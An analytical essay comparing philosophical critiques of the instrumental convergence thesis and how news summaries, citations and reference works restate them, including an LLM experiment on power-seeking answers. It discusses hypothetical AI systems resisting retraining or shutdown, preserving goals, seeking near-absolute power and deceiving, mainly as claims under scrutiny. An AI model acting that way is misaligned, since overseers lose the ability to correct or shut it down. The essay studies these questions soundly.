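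Whether technology is a convergent means in that case depends on how Sia's desires are distributed. If she values every world independently, as Gallow assumes, greater reach is no advantage, because distant worlds are no more likely to contain her favourite than nearby ones. If she values similar worlds similarly, greater reach probably helps with most goals. Gallow's assumption is a natural way to represent total ignorance, but it oddly implies that learning Sia loves a world with a million paperclips would tell us nothing about whether she would like one with a million and one. The assumption also gives almost no weight to goals like making as many paperclips as possible, which Bostrom's readers usually have in mind.

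Gallow recommends more empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires and, if so, which ones they are likely to have. He doesn't predict what it will find.

### Sharadin on what it means to promote a goal

Gallow uses expected utility to measure how well an act serves an agent's goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), starts with a more basic question: what does it take for an action to promote a goal at all? He thinks Bostrom's argument needs an answer, and he reconstructs the argument like this:

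1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise, as most philosophers do, and agrees that the conclusion would be dangerous. He thinks the second premise needs more support than intuition, because the conclusion might justify banning a technology. The premise seems obvious, since an agent with more energy than it needs can always trade the surplus for something else.

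On the most common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely than some baseline. Sharadin considers three baselines, using the example of Artie, who wants a job at Princeton. One baseline is how likely the agent would be to achieve the goal by doing nothing. If Artie will get the job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes his goal. But it doesn't count as promoting his goal on this account, because it is being compared with itself.

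Another answer is "than if the agent didn't do this particular thing". Suppose a letter to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and if he didn't write to one he would write to the other. Then writing to the head of department makes no difference to his chances, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees success.

The remaining answer compares the chance of achieving the goal just after the action with the chance just before. Artie, now employed, has a 95 per cent chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes sporadically, and almost none if he never publishes. He will probably publish regularly, so his chance beforehand is about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would then set back his goal, which seems wrong when he might otherwise publish nothing.

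Sharadin's solution is to state the comparison explicitly, because an action promotes a goal only relative to a specific alternative. For example, publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure if the alternative is never publishing, but not if the alternative is publishing regularly.

This changes how we should read claims about reasons. In Sharadin's example, Brett has a reason, almost whatever he wants, to cook and eat people when the alternative is cooking and eating poison. The claim sounds alarming if the alternative is left out, but Brett is a threat only if he is likely to face that choice.

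The same question applies to extreme resources. If the alternative is no resources, the second premise is plausible, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with vast resources than with none. But superintelligent agents will rarely have to choose between vast resources and none. If the alternative is a moderate amount, the conclusion would imply danger in many situations, but Sharadin says that the premise is then false. He is as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would be worse off with extreme wealth.

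He also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better. If the goal is to count all the sand on a beach, a world where the agent has counted 99 per cent of the grains fits better than one where it has counted half. He concludes that this account doesn't support Bostrom's argument either.

Sharadin's gum example is stronger than it first appears, because his goal is to buy the gum right now, and becoming a millionaire takes time. The example is less convincing for goals without a deadline. An agent with nothing else to care about could use more resources to guard against the small chance that something goes wrong, and Bostrom's agent that calculates digits of pi can always use another computer. Sharadin replies that the argument's conclusion was supposed to hold almost whatever the agent wants. Once its supporters restrict it to agents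 with unlimited goals, they have to show that AI systems will have such goals.

That is a fair demand. But Sharadin also suggests that we could avoid the dangerous choice between extreme resources and none by guaranteeing every agent, artificial or human, a basic income. This would work only for agents whose goals need no more than moderate resources, because an agent with unlimited goals would take the income and keep acquiring more resources.

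Sharadin limits his conclusion in two ways. He says that we shouldn't worry about these arguments "absent some alternative account of promotion" that delivers the troubling result. He also writes in his abstract that "we needn't be scared", but adds "at least not because of arguments concerning instrumental convergence". Without that qualification, this would be a claim about AI risk in general, which the paper doesn't defend.

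He also leaves aside how strong these reasons are, although he suspects they are weak. His argument isn't entirely independent of Gallow's work, which he cites for the claim that sampling goals at random doesn't give the result that most goals need extreme resources.

### Does a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom reasons that an agent that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them, so an agent that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them. If he is right, AI systems will tend to resist retraining.

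Southan, who posted the abstract on the Effective Altruism Forum as Rhyss, says the paper argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation. The argument depends on a distinction between means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality.

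Suppose an agent has the goal of making paperclips, pursues it all morning, and drops it at noon. It makes no paperclips in the afternoon, but by then it has no goal that requires any. The timing problem is that the agent never seems to have a goal and fail to take a means which that goal requires. If we called the agent foolish for giving up paperclips, we would be criticizing its choice of ends.

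The argument is more convincing when the goal simply lapses than when the agent acts to change it. If the agent presses a button at 11:59 that will replace its goal at noon, it still wants paperclips when it presses, and it can foresee that pressing will lead to fewer of them. Gallow models a choice of this kind, in which the agent, Sia, judges both options by her current desires. More often than not, keeping those desires is the better option by that standard.

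The two papers partly answer different questions. Southan and colleagues ask whether an agent that changes its goal breaks a rule of rationality. Gallow asks which choice an agent that maximises expected utility would probably make. If rationality permits but does not require agents to change their goals, they are also free to keep them, and real systems might do so because of how people build them. A LessWrong commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* made a similar complaint, calling it a debate over words. The commenter wrote that the entities to fear are those that want, in the way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, something incompatible with human values.

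The complaint goes a little too far, because people often describe goal preservation as a requirement of rationality. If Southan and colleagues are right, that description is wrong, and anyone who expects AI systems to preserve their goals needs a reason based on how those systems work. But such a reason is easy to find for a system that consistently chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips, because pressing the button would produce fewer.

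Gallow accepts that agents don't always preserve their goals. He describes an agent whose only aim is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its aim to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. This agent best achieves its goals by changing them. An agent that cares only about the present moment also has no reason to protect what it will want later.

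Taken together, the two papers do not refute Bostrom's whole list of five means. Gallow finds no support for four of them, and Southan and colleagues reject the fifth, but Gallow's method supports the fifth. Southan and colleagues' argument concerns what happens when an agent gives up a goal, so it gives no reason to doubt that agents would want to survive or gather resources.

### Tarsney's partial defence

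Tarsney describes the papers by Gallow and Thorstad as "primarily negative", meaning that Gallow and Thorstad find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but don't offer a comprehensive argument against it. He thinks there is something right about the idea, and he tries to state it more generally than Turner and colleagues did, without assuming that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time.

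In Tarsney's framework, an agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At any point, the agent can still bring about certain probability distributions over outcomes, which he calls lotteries. The wider the set of lotteries available to the agent, the more power it has.

In this framework, an agent is random if any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities in a different order, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. This definition is less demanding than Gallow's because it doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

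Tarsney defines several ways for one position to be more powerful than another. Under "inclusion", the more powerful position offers every lottery that the other does, and at least one more. A random agent will choose it more often than not. Under "interiority", the more powerful position extends the available lotteries in every direction, so the agent can do slightly better than anything it could do before. Almost every agent will choose such a position, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney doesn't say how much risk, and without knowing that, we can't answer Thorstad's point that wanting power is different from wanting it no matter what it takes.

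Gallow warned that it is easy to define power in a way that makes it useful by definition, and that nothing interesting follows. Tarsney concedes that his proofs about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but he thinks they cover several of Bostrom's means. An agent that survives could do nothing, with roughly the same effect as being dead, or it could do other things, so survival offers at least as many lotteries as death. Free information never removes an option, since the agent can always ignore it. Resources can make an agent better at pursuing almost anything, though Tarsney calls this connection "a bit more tenuous".

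Gallow finds no bias towards survival and Tarsney finds one because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that being dead and being alive but idle lead to the same outcomes. In Gallow's grand worlds, no two acts share an outcome, so these lead to different outcomes, and Sia might prefer either one. It also means that one act can never offer everything that another does. Tarsney calls his assumption "a modicum of idealization". It seems reasonable for an agent that cares only about effects on the world, such as the number of paperclips, but less so for one that cares about its own actions.

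Tarsney also makes the kind of comparison that Turner and colleagues make, between positions that offer different outcomes. In these cases, one position's set of lotteries contains a copy of the other's after some outcomes are swapped. He shows that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the larger set, and strictly more likely if the copy lies in the interior of that set.

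### Where power stops predicting

Real choices rarely fit any of these patterns, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore asks whether any measure of power could rank every pair of positions so that random agents would tend to choose the one with more power, and he proves that none can.

His proof compares two positions an agent could be in, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it eliminates the bad outcome, but only 5/6 if it boosts a good one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3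 if it eliminates a bad outcome and 1/2 if it boosts the good one.

So the easily pleased agent wants the power to prevent disasters, and the other wants the power to secure its favourite outcome. Neither ability amounts to more power in general. To predict which one an AI system would choose, we would need to know something about the process that produced its goals.

The thesis predicts more about agents close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can both prevent disasters and secure its favourite outcome, so it does not have to trade one ability for the other. No position could have higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Absolute power is an idealisation, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as attractive.

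How much the thesis predicts therefore depends on the kind of world advanced AI systems enter. If one of them has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, taking it would serve most goals, unless the attempt would require large sacrifices or the agent already expects to do very well without it. If there are many agents of comparable strength, as among humans today, seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life. In that case, Tarsney says, convergence may be relatively uninformative. This is the most useful result in the four papers for thinking about risk, because people can investigate separately which of these situations AI systems are likely to face.

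Tarsney is explicit about what he hasn't shown. Apart from the case of interiority, he gives no figures for how much more likely agents are to choose power, although he remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". He doesn't show that seeking power means taking it from others. If several people are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who made a suggestion, then each of them has absolute power over the toppings. (He expects more conflict among agents that want different things and won't defer.)

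He also gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. His argument leaves open the possibility that they will predictably have values that make them avoid power or use it well. He isn't sure how much weight he puts on the wider argument for catastrophic risk, partly because he thinks it is still unclear whether alignment will be hard.

The four papers compare as follows.

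| Paper | Claim it attacks | Undercuts or rebuts | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow | Agents with random desires would tend to pursue most of the means on Bostrom's list | Undercuts, although he calls the thesis "mostly false" | Biases towards certainty, keeping desires and keeping later choices; arguments based on the goals AI systems actually have |
| Sharadin | Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal | Undercuts the argument for dangerous convergence; rebuts the premise that extreme rather than moderate resources promote almost any goal | Danger from agents whose goals need extreme resources; arguments for AI risk that don't use instrumental convergence |
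| Southan and colleagues | Instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals | Rebuts, for this one item | The other means on Bostrom's list; the possibility that real systems keep their goals anyway |
| Tarsney | Some measure of power can rank all of an agent's options and predict its choices | Rebuts this claim with a proof, while defending part of the thesis | Power as a convergent goal where options can be ranked, especially near absolute power |

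## One 2026 paper and three summaries of it

In June 2026, Thorstad posted the second version of his critique on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers. Three other websites carry texts that repeat or seem to draw on it. ArxivLens reproduces the abstract. PulseAugur's *AI existential risk paper questions power-seeking argument* is a three-sentence summary with a line on the paper's likely impact. Machine Brief's *Debunking AI's Quest for Power* is a short article whose full headline adds "The Instrumental Convergence Myth". The PulseAugur and Machine Brief texts were online by 9 June.

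None of these sites is an authority on AI, but their texts are worth comparing. They probably share a source, yet someone who read only PulseAugur would get a different idea of what a philosopher had shown than someone who read only Machine Brief.

### The abstract and what it leaves out

Thorstad makes his main claims in the third and fourth of the abstract's five sentences. He writes that the argument from power-seeking rests on "a strong version" of the instrumental convergence thesis, then argues that none of the "leading defenses" he explores "establishes the thesis in a strong enough form" to support that argument. He ends by saying the result has implications for longtermism, the governance of AI, and the methodology of studying risks from artificial agents.

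Small changes to these sentences would greatly alter the claim. Without "strong version", Thorstad would seem to be attacking the whole thesis, including the modest claim that power is useful for many goals. Without "leading", he would seem to have examined every defence. If "none establishes" became "all are mistaken" or "the thesis is false", he would seem to be arguing that the thesis is false, when his arguments only undercut the support for it.

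ArxivLens keeps all of this because it copies the abstract word for word. But Thorstad doesn't explain the strong version in the abstract, and his name for it, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, first appears several pages into the paper. His caveat that he may not have covered every such argument also comes later. A reader new to the subject could therefore read the abstract carefully and still be unsure what the result is, including which weaker versions of the thesis survive.

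### PulseAugur

PulseAugur labels its summary as AI-generated, identifies the model family as Google's Gemini, and says that the summary used one source. The page gives Thorstad's name and the paper's title, prints the opening of the abstract, and links to arXiv, so readers can quickly check the summary.

PulseAugur summarises the paper fairly well. It reports that the concern about power-seeking rests on "a strong interpretation" of the thesis, and that the defences "do not sufficiently support the argument for power-seeking AI". That leaves open whether AI systems will seek power. The headline is also accurate, since Thorstad questions an argument.

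There are some small losses of precision. "Leading defenses" has become "existing defenses", which suggests a complete survey. "The argument for power-seeking AI" could be read as an argument for building such systems. PulseAugur also reduces the list of implications to AI governance and "long-term risk studies", apparently by merging longtermism with the methodology of studying risk. Its line on impact says the research scrutinises the "foundational arguments" for existential risk from AI, whereas Thorstad calls power-seeking "one leading ground for concern".

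The change involving the word "existing" does little harm in PulseAugur's summary, which still concludes only that the support is insufficient. It is the most important of these changes because Machine Brief makes a larger one of the same kind.

### Machine Brief on the thesis and its defenders

The table sets the main phrases side by side.

| Point | Thorstad | PulseAugur | Machine Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
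| What is in doubt | "a strong version" of the thesis | "a strong interpretation" of the thesis | The thesis, with no mention of stronger and weaker versions |
| Which defences fail | "leading defenses" | "existing defenses" | "each defense" |
| Verdict | None "establishes the thesis in a strong enough form" | They "do not sufficiently support the argument" | The claim "lacks the necessary evidence"; in the headline, it is a "myth" |
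| What follows | Concern about AI risk needs better support; other causes may become relatively more attractive | Unspecified implications for governance and risk studies | Address "real AI challenges" and don't "chase shadows" |

Machine Brief defines instrumental convergence as the notion that AI, "regardless of its ultimate goals, will seek more power and resources". This is fairly close to how Thorstad introduces the idea, which is roughly that a wide variety of agents will find that power helps them achieve their goals and so will pursue it. Machine Brief extends the claim to all AI, but some other writers come close to that. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whom Thorstad quotes, describe survival and resource acquisition as useful for "almost any final goal", although that is a claim about what is useful, not about what AI will seek.

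More seriously, Machine Brief omits Thorstad's division of the thesis into three claims. He objects to the arguments for the strongest one, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He grants a good deal about power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, writing, "It is not surprising that artificial agents would seek power in this sense." Machine Brief's readers learn of only one thesis. If they then hear that it is a myth, they will probably conclude that AI systems have no particular reason to seek power, which Thorstad doesn't argue.

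Machine Brief also exaggerates the defenders' position, reporting that they think "any AI, with enough capability, will autonomously head down a path of dominance". Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad reconstructs, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over people. The claim Thorstad criticizes is about what a wide range of agents would be likely to do. Neither is about every capable AI system, and a claim that was would be far easier to refute, because one harmless system would be a counterexample.

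Machine Brief then writes that "each defense falls short of proving that this scenario is inevitable, or even likely". The words "or even likely" are fair to Thorstad, who argues that the defences he considers fail to show that catastrophic power-seeking is likely. But few defenders are trying to prove that it is inevitable, and people often take precautions against events that are far from inevitable.

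"Each defense" is also inaccurate, because Thorstad examines one informal argument and one theorem, and hopes that his remarks apply to others. He cites a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that extends the theorem to trained agents, but he doesn't assess their extension separately. He also doesn't discuss Tarsney's partial defence of the claim that agents will tend to pursue power. Thorstad's criticisms might work against both, but a reader of Machine Brief would think that someone had already checked whether they do.

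### From missing support to "myth"

Apart from its headline, the article never states that instrumental convergence is false. Machine Brief writes that the claim "lacks the necessary evidence", that the argument for it "lacks solid ground", and that the hypothesis needs "rigorous backing". Like Thorstad's complaints, these are about missing support, but they are vaguer.

The phrase "lacks the necessary evidence" is still misleading, because it suggests that somebody looked for signs of power-seeking in real systems and found too little. Thorstad's paper mainly assesses arguments. He mentions a few experiments with simple systems and his exchange with GPT-4o, but he doesn't survey how existing AI systems behave when someone tries to shut them down or offers them more resources, so his paper doesn't show what such a survey would find.

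Machine Brief's headline goes further by using the words "debunk" and "myth", which both imply that the belief is false. This turns an argument that undercuts the case for a belief into one that rebuts the belief itself. The article is therefore a debunking retelling, assuming it retells Thorstad's paper.

Someone might defend the headline by appealing to the burden of proof. We call the Loch Ness monster a myth even though nobody has proved that it doesn't exist. Perhaps "myth" is also a reasonable word for any extraordinary claim whose best defences fail. Thorstad may seem to encourage this defence when he says that a strong claim needs an equally strong argument.

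But the case of the monster is different in two ways. First, people have searched the loch repeatedly, and a large animal would probably have left traces, so the failure to find any is a reason to think it isn't there. Thorstad's paper reports no such search, and the systems he writes about are mostly hypothetical. Second, a monster in the loch would be extraordinary. Thorstad argues that defenders of the power-seeking thesis haven't shown catastrophic power-seeking to be likely, but he doesn't claim it would be extraordinary for a superintelligent agent. Calling the thesis a myth requires a further argument that it was improbable to begin with, and Machine Brief doesn't offer one.

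Machine Brief makes a similar change when it discusses policy. It first asks what would follow for governance "if the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't hold". The next sentence drops the condition and says it is "key" to work on real challenges rather than "chase shadows". This advice makes sense only if the thesis is false, but Machine Brief moves from the question to the advice without showing that it is.

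### Where Thorstad partly agrees

Not all of the Machine Brief article is a distortion. Its statement that "we must ensure that our policies aren't based on unfounded fears" is close in substance, if not in tone, to Thorstad's view that so much international concern should rest on an equally strong argument. He might accept the statement as it stands if "unfounded" means "without adequate foundation".

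Machine Brief also asks whether the focus should be on "immediate, tangible AI impacts rather than distant and nebulous threats". Thorstad, discussing longtermism, similarly writes that what is at stake includes "the relative priority of immediate versus distant harms from artificial intelligence". His phrase "more speculative future threats" also resembles Machine Brief's "a speculative fear". So Machine Brief did not invent the idea that doubts about instrumental convergence might shift attention towards present harms.

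Thorstad suggests a smaller shift away from AI risk than Machine Brief does. He says that doubts about these threats may make it "relatively more attractive" to address other causes, which is compatible with thinking that work on AI risk is still worth funding. Machine Brief's phrase about shadows leaves no room for a partial shift, but the article is inconsistent. It later recommends guidance on the ethical use of AI and "not just containment strategies for hypothetical scenarios", which implies that some containment work should continue.

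The two texts also suggest different next steps. Thorstad wants concern about existential risk to have support that matches the policy interest in it. Some readers will prefer to close that gap by reducing the policy interest, but the project Thorstad names is finding better support. Machine Brief doesn't mention this project.

Other parts of the advice may be reasonable, but they have no basis in the paper. Thorstad doesn't discuss bias in AI systems, which Machine Brief lists as a real challenge, and he doesn't claim that concern about existential risk could "stall genuine progress and innovation". According to Machine Brief's *Editorial Policy*, the site clearly separates its own analysis from factual reporting, but this article mixes the two, so a reader can't tell which recommendations came from a researcher.

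### Is the article really about Thorstad's paper?

Machine Brief does not name a paper or author in the text of its article, so the connection to Thorstad is an inference. Machine Brief promises in its editorial policy to link to the original source in every article, which would settle the question. Without a link, the inference is based on timing and the order of topics.

The article starts with the belief that AI "may soon threaten humanity" and says this belief is gaining traction. Thorstad's abstract starts with increasing concern that AI "may soon pose an existential risk to humanity". Both texts then move to power-seeking as a ground for the concern, to instrumental convergence as what that ground depends on, and to the failure of its defences. Both finish with AI governance and longtermism. The last pairing is the best evidence, because longtermism is an unusual place for a short news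 article about AI agents to end up. (Machine Brief takes governance first, as Thorstad does in the body of the paper. In the abstract he lists longtermism first.)

The 2024 version of the critique is a less likely source for Machine Brief's summary. In that version's abstract, Thorstad criticises only theorems and doesn't mention governance or longtermism. Machine Brief's summary mentions both but not theorems, which fits the 2026 abstract well.

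These matches make it probable, but not certain, that a person or program wrote the article from the 2026 paper or its abstract. The article has no date, so it could be older than the paper, and many people have written about these topics in similar terms. If the article wasn't based on the paper, "myth" is still an unsupported headline, but Machine Brief has published a weak opinion piece rather than misreported Thorstad.

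A language model probably wrote most of the article, though this is unconfirmed. Several lines have nothing to do with the subject. Machine Brief writes that "The AI-AI Venn diagram is getting thicker", which makes no sense because both circles would be the same. Near the end, it writes "We're building the financial plumbing for machines" and asks who holds the keys if agents have wallets. It then says "this isn't a partnership announcement", though readers would have had no reason to think it was. These lines would make more sense in an article about AI and cryptocurrency. Perhaps a model had instructions or a template for that subject, and the word "convergence" triggered their use.

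Machine Brief says in its editorial policy that it uses AI tools for "initial drafting", among other tasks, and that a human editor reviews everything before publication. Its use of AI for drafting supports the suspicion but doesn't confirm it for this article. The Venn diagram is hard to reconcile with human review, unless the review was quick. The site has other signs of light editing. On a page about itself, the site advertises a glossary of more than 175 terms and, further down, one of more than 600. In February 2026, about six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, a ticker marked "Latest" on the site's *AI News & Insights* page still listed leaked benchmarks for that model.

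Machine authorship alone wouldn't explain the distortion, since PulseAugur's much more accurate summary is also machine-written. PulseAugur's text is shorter, relies on one named source and gives almost no advice. Any of these differences might have helped its accuracy, but two examples are too few to tell.

One of the three summaries retells the paper as a debunking, but three texts can't show how often people misreport critiques of this kind. The Machine Brief article's extreme headline attracts attention, and a dull, accurate summary elsewhere would be easier to miss. None of the three is a considered response by a named person who has read the paper, so they are evidence about automated or lightly edited websites, not about how philosophers or AI researchers understand Thorstad.

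The article's influence is also unknown. Machine Brief says it writes for "practitioners and builders" and collects material from more than 50 news feeds, but it publishes no readership figures. There is no evidence that what it wrote about instrumental convergence changed anyone's mind.

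## How scholars, commentators and forum writers restate the critiques

The Machine Brief article names no paper or author, so it provides little evidence of how people who have read the critiques describe them. Philosophers and AI researchers who cite the papers by name provide better evidence. Gallow's paper is the best test case because writers on both sides of the dispute cite it.

A fair one-sentence summary of Gallow must include his condition as well as his result. If we treat an agent's desires as a random draw, rationality produces three biases, only one of which (towards keeping one's desires) is on Bostrom's list. Gallow himself pointed critics to the condition when LessWrong readers questioned his draft. He replied that his account of rationality was standard, and that "the place I see to object" was his way of spreading probabilities over desires.

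The paper also contains lines that either side could quote. Gallow writes that the thesis has "its fair share of exaggerations and falsehood". In the next sentence he adds that, if random desires are the right model, its grains of truth "may give us reasons to worry about machine superintelligence". Either line, quoted accurately but without the other, would mislead readers about his view.

### Philosophers who cite Gallow

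Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite him in a reply to their critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. In an earlier paper they had described several "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive very powerful AI. They gave instrumental convergence as one reason to think the story in which people align AI with human values is less likely. Rory Svarc objected that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to destroy anyone, much as states compete for power but usually don't destroy their rivals.

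Cappelen and his coauthors are sympathetic, but they note that states deter one another, whereas people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They report that, according to Gallow, some traditional arguments for convergence may not work in traditional decision theory, "at least under the assumption of total ignorance" about AI systems' goals. They add that the issue is still under investigation and refer readers to Tarsney.

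This is a good summary. It includes Gallow's condition, covers only some of the arguments, and leaves the truth of the thesis open. It omits the three biases, which makes Gallow sound slightly more negative than he is. Goldstein probably knew the paper well, since Gallow thanks him for conversations and feedback.

Less convincingly, they suggest strengthening the case for convergence by assuming more about the environment, perhaps that people will constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the product of their labour, and frustrate most of their goals. In those conditions, they argue, a desire for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. That seems right, but it concerns what happens once an AI has such a desire. In Gallow's model, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in any one-off decision, however hostile its surroundings.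 To answer him, they would also have to assume something about what the agent wants.

Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a separate question. They ask how likely an AI is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If each probability were one half, the combined probability would be one in eight. They say that for their purposes the result only has to lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points. They rely so little on instrumental convergence that they can accept Gallow's critique and keep their position.

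When Thorstad discusses the power-seeking theorem, he reports that Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, and then gives Gallow's reasons for doubting that this leads to human disempowerment. Later, in a section titled "Nothing from nothing", he writes that Gallow's assumptions "severely restrict" the number of convergent goals, but doesn't mention the biases that Gallow found.

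Thorstad also states the lesson a little more generally than the proofs support. He says Gallow argues that we cannot show agents to be power-seeking in a problematic sense without more substantive assumptions about them. Gallow showed that one natural way of representing ignorance gives little support to Bostrom's list. Other ways might give more, and Tarsney, who sets up the problem differently, does find a bias towards survival. Thorstad qualifies his summary with "roughly put", and even his version only undercuts the thesis.

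A brief citation can also mislead readers without misstating anything. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) assesses arguments that advanced AI will resist shutdown, including the argument that self-preservation is useful for most goals. A footnote to that argument refers readers to Gallow, Sharadin, and Southan and colleagues for "pushback". The word is neutral, and all three papers do criticise arguments for instrumental convergence, but only Gallow discusses survival at any length. Sharadin mainly criticises the claim about extreme resources, though his question about what it means to promote a goal could apply to survival too. Southan and colleagues discuss only whether agents must keep their goals. A reader could easily take the footnote to mean that all three papers reject the claim about self-preservation.

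### Citations that get the details wrong

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, cite two of the critiques before describing an experiment. They write that these critiques "do not dissolve the safety concern" but change what researchers need to show empirically. They judge the strength of the critiques fairly but describe the arguments much less accurately.

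Some writers say that Southan and colleagues argue that the "timing and dominance of convergent drives" may be more constrained than usual accounts suggest. But the timing problem concerns whether an agent is irrational to give up a goal, not when drives appear or how strong they are.

Longterm Wiki, an online catalogue, makes a similar mistake. It describes the paper as an examination of "timing issues" that is relevant to how and when AI systems might pursue convergent goals. The description omits that the paper is a critique, so someone browsing the catalogue might expect it to support the thesis. The entry's credibility rating of four out of five is based on the paper's publisher and does not measure the quality of the summary.

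Alparslan and colleagues summarise Gallow as arguing that agents with different goals may pursue different intermediate strategies. That claim is true, but Bostrom would agree with it. Gallow's contribution was to work out how likely an agent with random desires is to choose particular means. The summary may be based on his title, *Instrumental Divergence*, but we can't tell.

Their paper's title and main result would be easy to retell as a debunking. They studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics, coding and similar problems. At 16 points, they gave the model the same 76 scenarios from the InstrumentalEval test. In one scenario, the model is helping to organise a climate conference,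 learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and has to say whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches" to managing them. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed signs of instrumental convergence, such as deception or evading shutdown.

GPT-4o flagged 19 of the model's 76 answers after the first training stage, which used example responses. It flagged 29 after a second stage, which used preferences between responses, 35 at step 200 of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and 9 in the finished model. For a larger model from the same family, the number fell from 27 after the first stage to 17 at the end.

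This evidence is too weak to support the summary "training removes power-seeking". The test measures what the model writes about imaginary situations. As Alparslan and colleagues point out, a lower score might mean only that the model has become less likely to express such reasoning.

They report that their second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 75 per cent of answers after the first stage and on 88 per cent at the end. Those are exactly the shares of answers that GPT-4o did not flag. The average gap between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score at both points. We would see this if Gemini had scored every answer zero. If it did, its scores did not fall between the two points, and the evidence for that fall comes from GPT-4o alone.

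Alparslan and colleagues do try to stop readers from retelling their work as a refutation of AI risk. They write that it "should not be used as evidence that RLVR-trained systems are broadly safe", and they ask researchers to test instrumental convergence under particular conditions instead of treating it as a slogan. This is consistent with Gallow's call for less speculation and more careful empirical work, even though they describe his argument poorly.

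Defenders of instrumental convergence can also make a critique look weaker than it is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI system is a disadvantage to that system whatever its goals. It summarises Gallow as showing that instrumental convergence is "weaker than advertised", because random desires produce only biases, not guarantees. But Bostrom never claimed a guarantee, and Gallow's main negative result is that random desires don't produce even a bias towards most items on Bostrom's list. The paper correctly reports two of the biases he did find, towards keeping desires and towards keeping later choices open. A reader who knew Gallow only from this summary would probably think he had confirmed most of the thesis in a weaker form.

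*The Veto Variable* gives a better reply to Gallow elsewhere, where it derives the direction of the incentive from premises about an agent's persistence, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. If those premises hold, his way of assigning probabilities to desires doesn't matter. But someone who doubts that a random agent would care about persisting will also doubt the premises. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction", which is close to Thorstad's distinction between finding power useful and pursuing it at any cost.

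Many newcomers will first look the subject up in a general reference work such as Wikipedia. In autumn 2026, its entry on instrumental convergence cited Omohundro, Bostrom and Stuart Russell, but not Gallow, Sharadin, Southan, Tarsney or Thorstad. It included some qualifications, such as Bostrom's remark that he doesn't expect the paperclip scenario to happen as described. Leaving out the critics doesn't misrepresent them, but readers who first hear of them from a headline about a myth won't find an account of their arguments there to compare it with.

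### HAL 9000 and the argument from evolution

Some writers reject instrumental convergence without using any of these papers. One essayist on the website Human Progress uses HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to argue that people who fear self-preserving machines are projecting their own evolved nature onto them. In the film, HAL kills most of the crew after it learns that they plan to disconnect it. The essayist is probably the philosopher Maarten Boudry, because the essay mentions "my paper with Simon Friedrich" and Boudry has written about AI and natural selection with Simon Friederich.

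The essayist argues that we expect artificial agents to resemble evolved creatures because, until recently, those were the only goal-directed agents we knew. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, so evolved creatures have lasting goals and resist anyone who tries to change them. Nobody has bred AI systems in a blind struggle for survival. A chess program "wants" to win only in a loose sense, and it won't resist if someone unplugs it just before it delivers checkmate. The essayist concludes that a strong drive for self-preservation appears only under specific conditions, and isn't an inevitable result of intelligence or of complex, long-term objectives.

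The essayist is disagreeing with Bostrom, not retelling his critics' arguments. The essay doesn't cite Gallow, Sharadin, Southan, Tarsney or Thorstad, none of whom argues from evolution. Counting it as a distortion of their work would overstate how often their critiques are retold as debunkings.

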